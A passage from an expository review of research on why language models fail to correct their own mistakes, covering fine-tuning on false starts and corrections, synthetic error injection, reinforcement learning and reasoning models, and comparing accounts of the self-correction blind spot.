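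A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, and the blind spot fell by 76%. Over 98% of these examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably hadn't just learned how to solve the test problems. On the school mathematics questions, accuracy after an error in the model's own answer rose from 2% to 36%, which shows that a little training can make corrections more common. But accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65% to 56%, and this drop accounts for part of the 76% reduction.

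### Training on mistakes and their corrections

If polished text teaches models not to correct mistakes, adding mistakes and corrections to the training data should help. Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu tested this in 2024 by training small models from scratch on school-style word problems generated by a program. Each solution calculates one quantity at a time, and the usual mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating the others it depends on.

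The researchers inserted such false starts into correct solutions. Before each step, with a fixed probability, they added the name of a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, followed immediately by a marker meaning "go back". Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the models whose data included mistakes trained on fewer problems. The table gives accuracy on test problems longer than any in training.

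| Chance of a false start before each step | Accuracy, 23-operation problems (at most 15 in training) | Accuracy, 32-operation problems (at most 21 in training) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 84% |
| 5% | 84% | 87% |
| 10% | 91% | 87% |
| 20% | 92% | 92% |
| 50% | 94% | 94% |

The models made few mistakes even though they were trained on many. Suppose a solution has two correct next steps and eight wrong ones, and half the training examples contain a false start at that point. Each correct step then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable step picks a correct one. With a 20% chance of false starts in training, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

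In the earlier grammar experiment, training strings with one error tended to contain others. Here, a correction followed every false start, which taught the models how to return to a correct solution.

Models trained only on error-free solutions already had part of the skill needed to recover from errors. A small add-on trained to read a model's activations could detect with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be calculated. When the model had just named a quantity too early, the add-on detected the mistake about 60% of the time, but the model had never seen an example of what to do next.

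Detecting mistakes didn't help much on its own. The researchers used the model's activations to find them, deleted each faulty sentence and had the model try again, up to ten times per solution. Accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose from 78% to about 80%. The researchers suspect that a model has to revise its plan after a mistake, which repeated random attempts don't teach it to do.

They also tried to teach the skill by fine-tuning a model already trained on error-free solutions. With LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, accuracy on the same problems ranged from 63% to 79% across settings, and the best setting added less than two points. Training all the weights worked better but needed as much extra data as the original training.

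This seems to conflict with Tsui's success, which also used LoRA and far fewer examples. A likely explanation is that Llama's web training text already included people correcting themselves, so fine-tuning only had to make an existing behaviour more common. The small models had no corrections in their earlier training data and had to learn the behaviour from scratch. The experiments also measured different things, since Tsui tested recovery from planted errors and the other team tested accuracy on whole problems.

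### Learning from the model's own attempts

Artificial mistakes may not resemble the ones a model makes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained existing models to recognise and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks. When the models did detect their own errors, they often repeated them. They corrected their own mistakes less well than artificial ones, even when the artificial ones covered most of the kinds of mistake the models made.

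Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model learns from its own errors. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check grades the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Some of those successful attempts contain a mistake that the model later fixed. DAgger similarly trained game controllers on states they had reached themselves, but it needed an expert to supply the right action in each state. Reinforcement learning needs only a grade for the final answer, provided that the model sometimes recovers by chance.

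Models trained this way do recover more often. Tsui found that reasoning models had a small or, in some cases, negative blind spot, meaning they did better with errors in their own answers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary ones on several benchmarks. On tasks where step-by-step calculation helps, the reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, they made logical errors more often (51% of cases versus 41%) but recovered from many more of them. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the researchers class as pattern matching, the ordinary models recovered more often.

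Reasoning models can also recover from errors that someone else puts in their reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), they often still gave the right final answer after researchers inserted a mistake. A correct answer doesn't show that a model openly corrected the mistake, since it may have ignored the faulty text, as the Qwen3 models seem to have done with their earlier totals.

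### Missing examples or unused ability

If the coverage view is right, models should handle their own mistakes badly when their training data rarely shows such mistakes being repaired, and better once repairs are added. The results on school-style problems fit this prediction well, because the researchers controlled all the training data and chose in advance which examples to leave out.

Tsui's "Wait" result is harder to explain with the coverage view. Adding that one word restored most of the lost accuracy without any training, so the models must already have had the ability to correct those errors. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) interprets this to mean that ordinary text generation suppresses the ability. A defender of the coverage view can reply that the models had seen many corrections after words like "Wait", but few that came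 straight after a confident answer without such a cue. On this account, the training data lacked examples of when to start a correction.

This reply can be tested on models that have never seen a correction, such as the small models trained on error-free solutions. If "Wait" works because the pretraining text contains corrections, it should have no effect on these models. If it helps them too, the coverage view would need another explanation for the effect.

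A more serious problem for the view is that training on artificial errors didn't carry over to the models' own errors, even though the artificial ones covered most of the same kinds. Training errors may have to match the model's own in how they arise as well as in what they look like. A model that makes a mistake has usually assigned a high probability to the wrong step, and whatever caused it to do so may still affect its next attempt. An artificial error need not have such a cause in the model, which would make it easier to correct.

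Go programs face the same difficulty with less chance to recover. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often collapsed only one move before it lost its ring of stones, just as the models trained on error-free solutions often detected a mistake only after writing it. Unlike a language model, which can write that it is going back, KataGo can't take back a move. It can try out moves in its search and reject them before it plays, which is its nearest equivalent to reasoning before an answer. This helps only if the search goes far enough for the network to detect the danger. Similarly, a language model's reasoning can correct a mistake only if something in that reasoning reveals it.
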